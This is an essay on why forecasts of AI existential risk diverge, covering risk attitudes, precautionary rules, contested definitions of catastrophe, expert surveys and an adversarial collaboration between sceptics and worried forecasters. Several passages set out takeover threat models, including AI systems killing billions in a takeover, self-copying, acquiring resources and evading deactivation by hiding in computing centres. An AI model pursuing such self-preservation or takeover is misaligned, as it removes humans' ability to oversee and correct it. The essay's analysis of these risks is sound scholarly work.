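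*Moral encroachment* is the thesis that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. In one of Quanbeck and Worsnip's examples, the waiters at a black-tie wedding are dressed like the guests. Nearly all of the couple's friends are white and most service workers in the city are Black, so when a guest sees a Black man in a tuxedo, he concludes that the man is a waiter. The man is another guest, and the belief seems to wrong him even though the statistics supported it. Someone might similarly argue that we need unusually good evidence before believing that the staff of an AI company don't care whether humanity survives. A forecaster could accept this and still assign the claim a credence, unless moral encroachment applies to credences too. Quanbeck and Worsnip add that some beliefs, such as racist ones, seem wrong however strong the evidence, which suggests that the objection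 to them is moral rather than evidential.

Some defenders of encroachment hold that a belief needs *less* evidence when failing to hold it would be very harmful. A person who thinks it would be disastrous to ignore AI risk might then claim that fairly weak evidence justifies believing that catastrophe is coming. But they don't need that belief to act. When missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a credence of 3% is enough.

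### Risk attitude

Differences in risk attitude can also divide people who share a credence. The philosopher Lara Buchak models them with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, its value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the chance of the better outcome, u measures how good an outcome is, and r sets how much weight the person gives to that chance. The gamble guarantees at least the worse outcome, and r(p) determines how much a chance of something better adds to it. When r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. When r(p) = p², the person gives a chance of improvement less weight than its probability.

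Suppose an AI project has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth 0. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 = 90. Its risk-weighted value, with r(p) = p², is 0.81 × 100 = 81. If the alternative is a safe policy worth 85, a risk-neutral person will choose the project and a risk-averse person who uses this weighting will choose the safe policy, even though both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The risk-neutral person would accept up to a 15% chance of catastrophe, and the risk-averse person only up to about 7.8%.

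Bets can distinguish a risk-averse person who thinks the project has a 10% chance of failing from a risk-neutral person who thinks the chance is 19%, even though both value the project at 81. Suppose someone separately offers each of them a prize worth 100 if the project *fails*. The risk-neutral person will value this offer at 19, while the risk-averse person will value it at 0.1² × 100 = 1. She gives less weight to any chance of a gain, whether it depends on the project's success or its failure, so her caution doesn't come from a pessimistic forecast.

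Quanbeck and Worsnip note that Buchak thinks practical rationality permits different attitudes to risk, so on her view neither person has made a mistake. But risk aversion doesn't always favour caution about AI. If humanity faces serious dangers even without advanced AI, as Aaronson thinks, then not building it is also a gamble, and a risk-averse person has to apply r to both options.

### Precautionary principles

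Precautionary principles offer an alternative to weighing average harms and benefits. Vredenburgh's rough version, in a 2025 reply to Cappelen and colleagues, is that decision-makers should not choose policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. This seems to favour a ban on any AI that might destroy humanity, but Vredenburgh draws on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma to argue that the verdict depends on which choices a decision-maker considers together.

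Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and each new AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing it. Each release is allowed on its own, but a plan to release fifty systems has a total risk of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, and is forbidden. The rule does not specify whether to judge the single release or the whole plan. Officials will also find it hard to notice when the total becomes too high, because the limit is usually vague and one more system seems to make little difference.

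Vredenburgh thinks the problem is clearest for harms that build up across many systems. Banks can become steadily more fragile for decades before a shock causes a financial crisis for which no single bank is responsible. Widespread use of AI might weaken political and economic institutions in the same way. She doubts that politicians will consider choices about using AI together, because they have been short-sighted about climate change.

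Häggström has a similar worry about the Faust parameter. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one company's next model, it is presumably acceptable for the model after that and for every competitor's models. At 2% each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Two people who agree about the risk of every release can therefore disagree about what precaution requires, because one considers the next release and the other the next fifty. Part of this disagreement may be factual. If releasing one system makes the next release more likely, a forecast of the first release's consequences should include some of the risk from later ones. Weighing average harms against benefits largely avoids the problem, at least if the releases are equally useful, since fifty releases bring roughly fifty times the risk and benefit of one.

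A more extreme rule is the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, under which people minimise the loss they would expect if the least favourable hypothesis were true. Jeffrey objected that someone who always followed it would be treating nature as an opponent that knew what they valued and tried to take it away, though he allowed that maximum caution might be wise in some circumstances. Wald had proved that, under weak conditions, the rule leads to the same choice as maximising expected utility with the least favourable credences possible. An observer could therefore easily conclude that someone following the rule expects the worst, when they are only planning for it.

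Precaution can also take the form of a burden of proof. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they release it. Failure to show this would bar release, but it would be evidence of danger only if the developer of a safe system would have been more likely to succeed. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet. If so, even the developer of a safe system might be unable to prove that it is safe, and the failure would be little reason to raise one's credence in catastrophe.

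## Which AI forecasts have value judgments built in?

Two people can expect the same future and still give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because they disagree about which futures would be catastrophes. Rudner and Douglas examined how values affect the handling of uncertain evidence. Here the value judgment comes earlier, because estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe requires some view of what makes a future terrible.

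Philosophers follow Bernard Williams in calling a concept *thick* if it both describes and evaluates. "Courage" is thick, because calling people brave describes how they face danger and also praises them for it. Social scientists often use thick concepts, as in the claim "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being", an example from Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* Researchers can test this claim with data on commuters, but first they have to decide what well-being is. Some psychologists take it to be a favourable balance of emotions, others satisfaction with one's life, and others functioning well. A tortured artist who wholeheartedly endorses her life is doing well if well-being is satisfaction and badly if it is a favourable balance of emotions, and more data on her moods will not show which standard is right.

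Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about causes or correlations *mixed* if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. "AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100" fits this description. Events could show whether the forecast was accurate, but only if we had already decided what counts as an existential catastrophe.

How researchers define a term limits what they can find. In Alexandrova's example, a researcher who believes that only virtuous people can flourish will report low well-being in a community of sociopaths. Similarly, a forecaster who counts every future run by AI as a catastrophe cannot predict a benign AI takeover. Using such a definition isn't the moralistic fallacy. Alexandrova thinks a mixed claim can be impartial as long as values play no further part once researchers have chosen their measures, methods and standards of proof. By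 this test, forecasters may use their moral views when choosing a question, but not when answering it.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Even defining existential catastrophe as extinction involves value judgments. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, so only *premature* extinction can be a catastrophe. She also thinks that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view if its replacement is also intelligent and sentient. Her best version of the extinction-based definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

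That leaves out some outcomes that seem about as bad, such as a permanent global dictatorship under which most people live miserably. Bostrom's 2013 definition therefore adds the "permanent and drastic destruction" of Earth-originating intelligent life's "potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord's definition, in *The Precipice* (2020), is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent, because extinction also destroys potential and Ord uses "humanity" broadly. Bostrom's word "desirable" makes the value judgment explicit. Ord must intend something similar, since humanity also has the potential for endless misery, and losing that potential would not be bad.

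Potential is surprisingly hard to define. It could be defined as the value of the best future that remains possible. But Greaves imagines a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The takeover was surely a catastrophe, yet humanity has lost no potential by this definition, because the best possible future is still open. Potential could instead be defined as how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Dictatorships would still not count as losses of potential, because they are cases in which humanity acts badly.

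Greaves concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large share of the expected value of humanity's future. On this scale, immediate, painless extinction has a value of zero, and "large" could reasonably mean 50% or 90%.

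Greaves considers defining existential catastrophe by actual rather than expected value, but this has odd results. If helping a stranger across the road led, through events nobody could foresee, to a global dictatorship a century later, the help would count as an existential catastrophe. Expected value can also pick out the wrong event. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, and the public later finds out. The discovery makes the future look much worse, but the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. Greaves therefore looks at what an event would cause, not at what it would be evidence of.

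Under her definition, whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on forecasts as well as values. Suppose two people agree that a flourishing future is worth 100, permanent stagnation 10 and extinction 0. The optimist gives flourishing a 90% chance and stagnation 10%, for an expected value of 91. The pessimist gives flourishing 5% and stagnation 95%, for an expected value of 14.5. If the world's governments then permanently ban new technology and make stagnation certain, the expected value falls to 10, a loss of 89% by the optimist's forecast and 31% by the pessimist's. If a "large" loss means at least half, the ban is an existential catastrophe by the optimist's forecast but not by the pessimist's.

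### One forecast, four probabilities

The choice of definition can change a p(doom) more than years of research would. In this invented example, a forecaster divides the possible states of the world in 2100 into five:

| Outcome | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 2% |
| Harsh permanent disempowerment: AI systems rule and people live badly | 5% | 7% |
| Comfortable permanent disempowerment: AI systems rule and people live well | 8% | 15% |
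| Permanent stagnation: people rule but technology stops advancing | 10% | 25% |
| Anything else | 75% | |

One forecaster might put the probability of existential catastrophe at 2% if only extinction counts, 7% if harsh disempowerment also counts, 15% with comfortable disempowerment added, and 25% with stagnation added as well. Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes includes a form of stagnation, the permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is feasible. Another forecaster might give 15% to extinction alone. If the first forecaster counts both kinds of disempowerment but not stagnation, both could quote a p(doom) of 15% and believe they agreed, though the second thinks extinction more than seven times as likely as the first does.

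Population ethics, which concerns the value of bringing people into existence, helps determine which rows count. On the *totalist* view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being over everyone who ever lives, so the loss of a vast future population is enormously bad. On a person-affecting view, extinction may be bad mainly because existing people die. Someone who gives high priority to preventing suffering might think harsh disempowerment worse than extinction. Greaves notes that some people even think early extinction would be good on balance, because of what humans do to animals. People who hold that view can't define an existential catastrophe as anything about as bad as extinction, but they may still want a term that covers permanent dictatorship.

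The moral status of AI systems makes this harder. Suppose that in both kinds of disempowerment, AI systems control nearly all the resources within humanity's reach. A totalist may think that little of value has been lost if these systems have rich conscious lives and their well-being counts as much as ours, but almost everything may have been lost if they feel nothing. Even then the loss is not certain because, as Greaves points out, unfeeling AI systems could create large numbers of happy beings of some other kind.

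One definition can therefore include outcomes that another leaves out, so they cannot all be ranked from narrow to wide. A totalist who is confident that AI rulers would flourish might count extinction without successors and stagnation, which add up to 12%. Someone concerned with the people alive now might count extinction and harsh disempowerment, which add up to 7%. The totalist looks more worried about AI, even though both accept every forecast in the table.

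### Survey questions and thresholds

Surveys often leave these choices to the respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the largest survey of its kind, asked 2,778 published AI researchers for their predictions. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), its questions were nearly identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

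One question in the series asks respondents to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 the median respondent gave the worst category 5%. The examples define only the two ends of the scale, so respondents had to decide how good or bad an outcome like comfortable disempowerment would be. Two researchers with the same expectations could therefore have given different answers.

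Another question was about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This narrows the range of outcomes, but respondents still have to judge what is as severe as extinction. In 2022 the median answer was 5% when the question covered future AI advances in general. It was 10% when the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, even though this is a special case of the general question. Different respondents answered the two versions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. But a difference in values is a poor explanation for it, since both versions used the same definition of the outcome.

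Other effects of wording have nothing to do with values. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". The definition of extinction cannot explain a gap that large, so we should be careful about blaming definitions whenever two surveys disagree.

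The institute took a stricter approach when it brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, define an existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse means one of two things, starting before 2100 and lasting for at least a million years:

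- The world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, about 1% of its output in 2022.
- The human population stays below one million.

The organisers had wanted something closer to Ord's definition. They dropped "unrecoverable dystopia" and the destruction of humanity's potential because they could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether either had happened. Their advisers from the worried side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

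Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments on the post. He thought human extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and he estimated that the institute's definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. Someone who shared his view and put the chance of such a catastrophe at 40% would report only about 10% under the institute's definition.

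Greenblatt expects AI systems that take over to expand the economy enormously and keep some humans alive. In one of his scenarios, they kill billions of people in a violent takeover but leave the survivors a tiny fraction of a vast stock of resources. The economy grows and the population never falls below one million, so this is not an existential catastrophe by the institute's definition. In another scenario, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully and gradually acquire most of the world's wealth and power. Greenblatt counts this as an existential catastrophe too, because humanity loses control of its long-run future. He accepts that others might not think it so bad, since existing people could live full and comfortable lives.

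The institute also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The new definition changed the estimates, but the two groups still disagreed, with the worried group's median far higher.

### AGI, alignment and good outcomes

Timelines can also contain value judgments. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly what people can do, but someone has to decide which human abilities matter. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in "more than 95% of economically relevant domains". That definition covers accountancy but leaves out physical skill, and perhaps also comforting a friend or raising one's own children. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to outdo people at desk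 work by 2030 and at nursing by 2045. Her AGI timeline could be either date, depending on whether the definition includes nursing.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors have argued that definitions of AGI embody incompatible values, and that people often present the choice between them as technical. The choice is not always moral, since a researcher may pick a threshold because it is easy to test. Once a definition lists the tasks and the required standard, people can forecast when AI will meet it even if they think the list misses everything important about intelligence.

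The answer to "Will we solve alignment?" depends on whose goals an AI system should share. A system that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator but hardly with his subjects. A forecaster might reasonably answer 70% if the question means whether companies will learn to make AI systems do what their operators want, and 20% if it means whether those systems will serve humanity as a whole.

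Greenblatt suggested a test for AI takeover that avoids some of this ambiguity. AI systems in control of the world would count as a takeover if nobody had intended them as successors, or if the group that appointed them would, in hindsight, much prefer to have appointed better-aligned systems or kept control. This makes alignment a fact about what a particular group would think, which even that group's enemies could try to predict. Whether the result is good is a separate question. A dictator might be delighted with AI successors that ran a permanent dictatorship, which Greaves would probably call an existential catastrophe.

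Losing control is also different from a bad outcome. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, and noted that not every participant would regard this as bad. Greenblatt asked whether such displacement would include people deferring to AI advisers that truly served their interests, or slowly enhancing themselves until they became artificial intelligences.

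### Separating the ethics from the risk analysis

A well-known critique of existential risk research is that its central definition mixes ethics with risk analysis. In *Democratising Risk* (2024, revised from a 2021 preprint), Cremer and Kemp argue that the dominant approach combines three moral views that few people share: total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and *transhumanism* (the view that ways of living beyond present human limits are worth exploring). They point out that Bostrom's account puts nuclear extinction in the same category as a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress.

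Ord's definition looks more neutral because it doesn't specify what humanity's potential is. He proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then use a "Long Reflection" to work out what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is. They concede that an asteroid strike would eliminate many plausibly good futures on almost any view, but they think that whether some other developments count as risks depends on the observer's values. Transhumanists may see slower technological progress as a threat to humanity's potential, while others see faster progress as the threat. Cremer and Kemp add that an abstract definition can hide a researcher's values, whereas the values in Bostrom's definition are at least easy to see and reject.

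They also complain that the definitions are too vague for a risk assessment that someone else could repeat, because they do not say how much potential must be lost or how likely the loss must be to last. They propose four separate subjects:

- *Extinction ethics* asks how good or bad human extinction would be.
- *Existential ethics* asks how good or bad different forms of society would be.
- The study of *catastrophic risks* asks what makes global catastrophes more or less likely.
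- The study of *extinction risks* asks what makes human extinction more or less likely.

Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. Separating value judgments from forecasts would prevent at least this common mistake. Alexandrova uses *inattention* for the danger that researchers fail to notice their own value judgments, and distinguishes it from *imposition*, which is building in values that the people affected have good reason to reject. Readers of Ord's figure can also fail to notice the value judgment in it, even if Ord was aware of it.

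Forecasters can arguably avoid most of this confusion by stipulating a descriptive threshold, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. A totalist and someone who thinks extinction would be a blessing can both estimate the chance that fewer than a million people will be alive in 2100. Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would help discussion, because people who agree on which events count may still disagree about how bad they are. With an evaluative definition, they may agree about the badness but not about which events count, and she sees no clear advantage either way. For forecasting, though, the descriptive definition is better, because two people can compare their probabilities only if they are estimating the chance of the same thing. Greaves suggests keeping the evaluative concept and using it to motivate separate, less value-laden studies of particular events, which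 is close to what Cremer and Kemp want.

Alexandrova raises a more general problem for this kind of solution. The philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished endorsing a standard from estimating how far something meets it. Using this distinction, a scientist could say "*if* well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes reduce it" without taking a view on what well-being is. Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose which standard to study, and that similar choices recur throughout the research. She adds that scientists learn about values from facts. For instance, developmental psychologists came to think attachment crucial to children's well-being partly by learning what institutions did to orphans. *Values in Science*, a reply to Alexandrova, disputes that scientists lose any knowledge by restating mixed claims as conditionals.

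Alexandrova is right that stating claims as conditionals does not keep values out of the choice of what to study. But if a forecaster says "if only extinction counts, the probability is 2%", people who reject that definition of doom can still use the figure. That is much better than an unexplained p(doom), which they cannot use.

The thresholds in the institute's definition exclude the futures that Greenblatt fears most, and probably exclude most dictatorships too. The definition also draws a sharp line at a million people, though few people would think a world with 990,000 survivors is very different from one with 1,010,000. Its requirement that a collapse last a million years is precise but impractical to check.

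Precision also doesn't tell a decision-maker how much an outcome matters. Suppose someone uses the table above and considers extinction and harsh disempowerment equally bad, at 1,000 units each, comfortable disempowerment less bad, at 300, and stagnation less bad still, at 100. The expected loss is

0.02 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.08 × 300 + 0.10 × 100 = 104

Multiplying the probability under the widest definition of "existential catastrophe" by the badness of extinction gives 0.25 × 1,000 = 250. Using the probability under the narrowest definition gives 20. The full calculation does not use the term, so its result does not depend on which definition is right. Someone with different values can keep the probabilities and change the units of badness.

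However, the table may not have the rows they need. Someone who cares most about animals would want to know how many of the futures under "anything else" involve factory farming on other planets, and the forecaster may never have considered that question.

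## Do experts disagree about AI risk over values or over facts?

Experts' estimates of p(doom) differ partly because they define doom differently, but they also give very different answers to the same question. In a Forecasting Research Institute project in April and May 2023, a sceptical group and a worried group both used the institute's definition of existential catastrophe, which was extinction or unrecoverable collapse. The sceptics began with a median forecast of 0.1% for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the worried group began with 25%.

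The gap might come from a disagreement about facts, or one or more groups might have let their values affect their forecasts.

The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

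### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 22 people. The eleven "sceptics" had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Nine were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, and two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

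The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and held regular video calls in which opponents had to summarise each other's views. After eight weeks, the median forecast was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among concerned participants. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts and none had raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to policymakers' response to recent AI progress rather than to anything a sceptic had told them. The closest final forecasts across the two groups were 2%, from the most worried sceptic, and 2.4%, from the least worried concerned participant.

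Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

The organisers also chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree. In the online discussion of the summary by Jhrosenberg and colleagues, Alex Lawsen, who took part, pointed out that failing to persuade sceptics picked for their scepticism is much weaker evidence against an argument than failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. David Mathers replied that the wider group of superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had not changed their views much either. Both points seem right, but they don't settle why so much discussion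 changed people's views so little.

### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations, the first being that the two sides had not understood each other. In a final survey, each participant listed the best arguments for both sides, and the lists matched well. The main mismatch concerned values. Sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to list precaution among the best reasons for concern. The concerned participants mostly gave factual reasons, such as rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and companies' incentives to be careless. They did not seem to think that their high forecasts rested on caution.

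The second explanation is that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. Organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger risk, and turned the most promising into precise forecasting questions. Participants then estimated how likely each event was and what their p(doom) would be if it happened.

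One of the best cruxes was about dangerous autonomous capabilities. It asked whether ARC Evals, an organisation now called METR that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do three things:

- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without help
- acquire resources effectively
- avoid being deactivated when operating "in the wild"

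The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. A positive answer would raise the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, while a negative one would lower the median concerned participant's forecast to about 23%. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Even a published conclusion might not end the argument, because the third ability, avoiding deactivation, is ambiguous. An AI system could do this by starting a new copy whenever someone shut one down, or by breaking into secure computing centres and hiding there, which would be much harder.

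A crux that closed most of the gap would have been surprising. A person's present credence should equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by probability. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% thought there was a 10% chance of learning something by 2030 that would raise their forecast to 1%. That possibility alone would account for their whole forecast, because 10% × 1% = 0.1%. A consistent sceptic must therefore consider a large change of mind unlikely, whatever question they are asked.

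For both the concerned participants and the sceptics, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs. Sceptics cared more about whether the typical superforecaster would come to see at least a 5% chance of extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues think these questions matter mainly because a trusted person's change of mind suggests that new evidence has appeared. That is a reasonable basis for updating, although people may also find it easier to trust those who share their values.

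Long-term expectations, the third explanation, account for more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

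The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and widened the set of bad outcomes to include a halving of the human population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median was then 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Because the period and the outcomes both changed, we can't tell from the medians alone which change brought the groups together. But the sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100.

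How much agreement this amounts to depends partly on values. A longtermist who cares equally about people in every century may see little difference between 30% and 40%. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will think the difference between 2045 and 2450 matters far more.

### Differences in worldview

The last explanation was that the groups' worldviews differed on more than AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so they thought rapid human extinction was unlikely from the start. The concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others. For instance, many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents.

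The groups also differed in how far they trusted long theoretical arguments. The median concerned participant would cut their forecast of catastrophe to 2% if, by 2030, there were a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. The same solution would not change the median sceptic's forecast. Sceptics responded more to demonstrations, and their median forecast would rise to 1.3% if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030.

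These are disagreements about how to predict the future, and past cases could in principle help settle them. For example, someone could count how many old forecasts based on long arguments were accurate. Mathers, however, doubted that trust in long arguments should be called a worldview before anyone had checked whether the concerned group also trusted them on other subjects. If the group relied on such arguments only about AI, its members might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to.

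Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the sceptics, offered a more charitable explanation. People who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while people who expect a break with it have to explain why, usually in several steps. Mathers accepted this but didn't think it helped the concerned side's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

Both groups reasoned in the same way about long chains of events. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Each side treated the outcome it expected as the default and asked the other to establish every step away from it. The choice of default can be a factual judgment about what usually happens. It can also reflect a view about which side should bear the burden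 of proof, which depends on which mistake would be worse.

### What podcast guests disagree about

An adversarial collaboration needs willing opponents and a lot of their time. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, instead used language models to analyse what people had already said in public. They covered almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which features long interviews with scientists, technologists and other guests.

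The models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. They then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises supporting them, including premises that the guest left unstated but the argument seemed to need. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work with the source material and produced the final version. They sorted the premises into five types:

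- *Factual* premises concern the present or past, such as "a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible".
- *Forecasts* concern the future, such as "superintelligence will emerge gradually".
- *Causal* premises say what leads to what, such as "good AI systems can be used against rogue ones".
- *Definitional* premises say what a term means or covers.
- *Evaluative* premises say what is good, bad or desirable.

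For each topic, the models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. If the two conclusions were incompatible, the models looked for the premises on which the arguments conflicted. They marked each conflict between premises either as a *root*, which doesn't depend on another conflict, or as one that would disappear if the speakers settled a root.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, are at opposite ends of the range of p(doom), but both think extinction would be unacceptable. The models found seven conflicts between them, three of which were roots. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a catastrophe recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a danger that allows no second chance. The other four conflicts,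 including one over whether engineers can reliably build obedience into AI systems, would disappear if they agreed about the first of these.

Koçak and colleagues compared how common each type was among the root conflicts with how common it was among the speakers' premises. If people were equally likely to clash over every kind of premise, the two percentages would match. The results for existential risk and for jobs were as follows, with definitions making up the small remainder:

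| Type | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: root conflicts | Jobs: premises | Jobs: root conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

In the debate about existential risk, about two-thirds of the root conflicts were over causal claims and forecasts, and about one in nine were over values. The models examined 9,182 pairs drawn from only 193 conclusions, so each conclusion was used many times. Koçak and colleagues accounted for this repetition in their margins of error, and values were still underrepresented.

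Forecasts mattered even more in the debate about jobs, where speakers mainly disagreed about whether AI will create new work to replace what it destroys, as earlier technologies did. But individual disputes can differ from the average. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they had four root conflicts. Two were causal, about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labour market will adjust without help. The other two were evaluative, about whether the transition is desirable and whether it calls for urgent action even if people benefit on average.

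Values seemed to play a larger part in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion app Replika, argued that conversations with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the reductions she had measured but thought real human contact was preferable, so better evidence about loneliness would not have settled their argument. In this debate, evaluative claims made up 25.6% of premises and 33.4% of all conflicts. However, the debate contained only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, and the difference could be due to chance. Causal claims were still the most common source of root conflicts, at 42.3%.

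### Unspoken values

Many speakers never state their values, so it is hard to conclude that values matter little. Koçak and colleagues found that 42.5% of evaluative premises were implicit, compared with about 5% of forecasts. They reply that their models filled in the missing premises, so conflicts over unstated values could still show up in the analysis.

This only partly answers the objection. When someone argues that AI is dangerous because it could kill everyone, a model can infer that the speaker thinks extinction would be bad, but not how bad, because the argument would make equal sense with almost any answer. In the earlier example about a pause, person A valued the loss at 1,000 units and person B at 50. Both would have said that extinction was terrible, and the models would probably have recorded no disagreement about values.

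Counting disagreements also doesn't show how much each one matters. If two people have eight small factual disagreements and one large moral one, values account for only 11% of their disagreements. The moral disagreement could still be the only one whose resolution would change what either of them wants governments to do.

Some evaluative premises are not moral. The models classified the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof" as evaluative, although it is a standard for judging evidence. The share of conflicts that concern morality could therefore be below 11.1%.

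Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students check the arguments extracted from thirty of the summaries. The students accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but the percentages in the table also depend on a later step, in which the models identified conflicts between arguments and classified each conflict as being about facts or values.

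As further support, Koçak and colleagues cite the institute's adversarial collaboration, in which they say unstated values had "every opportunity to surface". But Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, and none was a difference in moral values. They asked participants for probabilities and for events that would change them, and participants could give both without saying how much future generations count or how much risk is acceptable. The project is therefore good evidence that the two groups expected different futures, but much weaker evidence that they had the same values.

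### Knowledge and track records

If the disagreement is factual, one group might know more than the other. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21% of respondents had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. The experts least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

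Ignorance of the arguments for AI risk may explain some of the indifference among AI researchers in general, but it doesn't explain the scepticism of people who have studied the subject. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had read the arguments and discussed instrumental convergence for weeks, and their median forecast barely changed. Concern may also lead people to learn the arguments rather than result from learning them, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

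Field also found that 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Experts could agree with this, or with the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and still make very different forecasts.

Track records are another way to find out who knows more. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The tournament also included near-term questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

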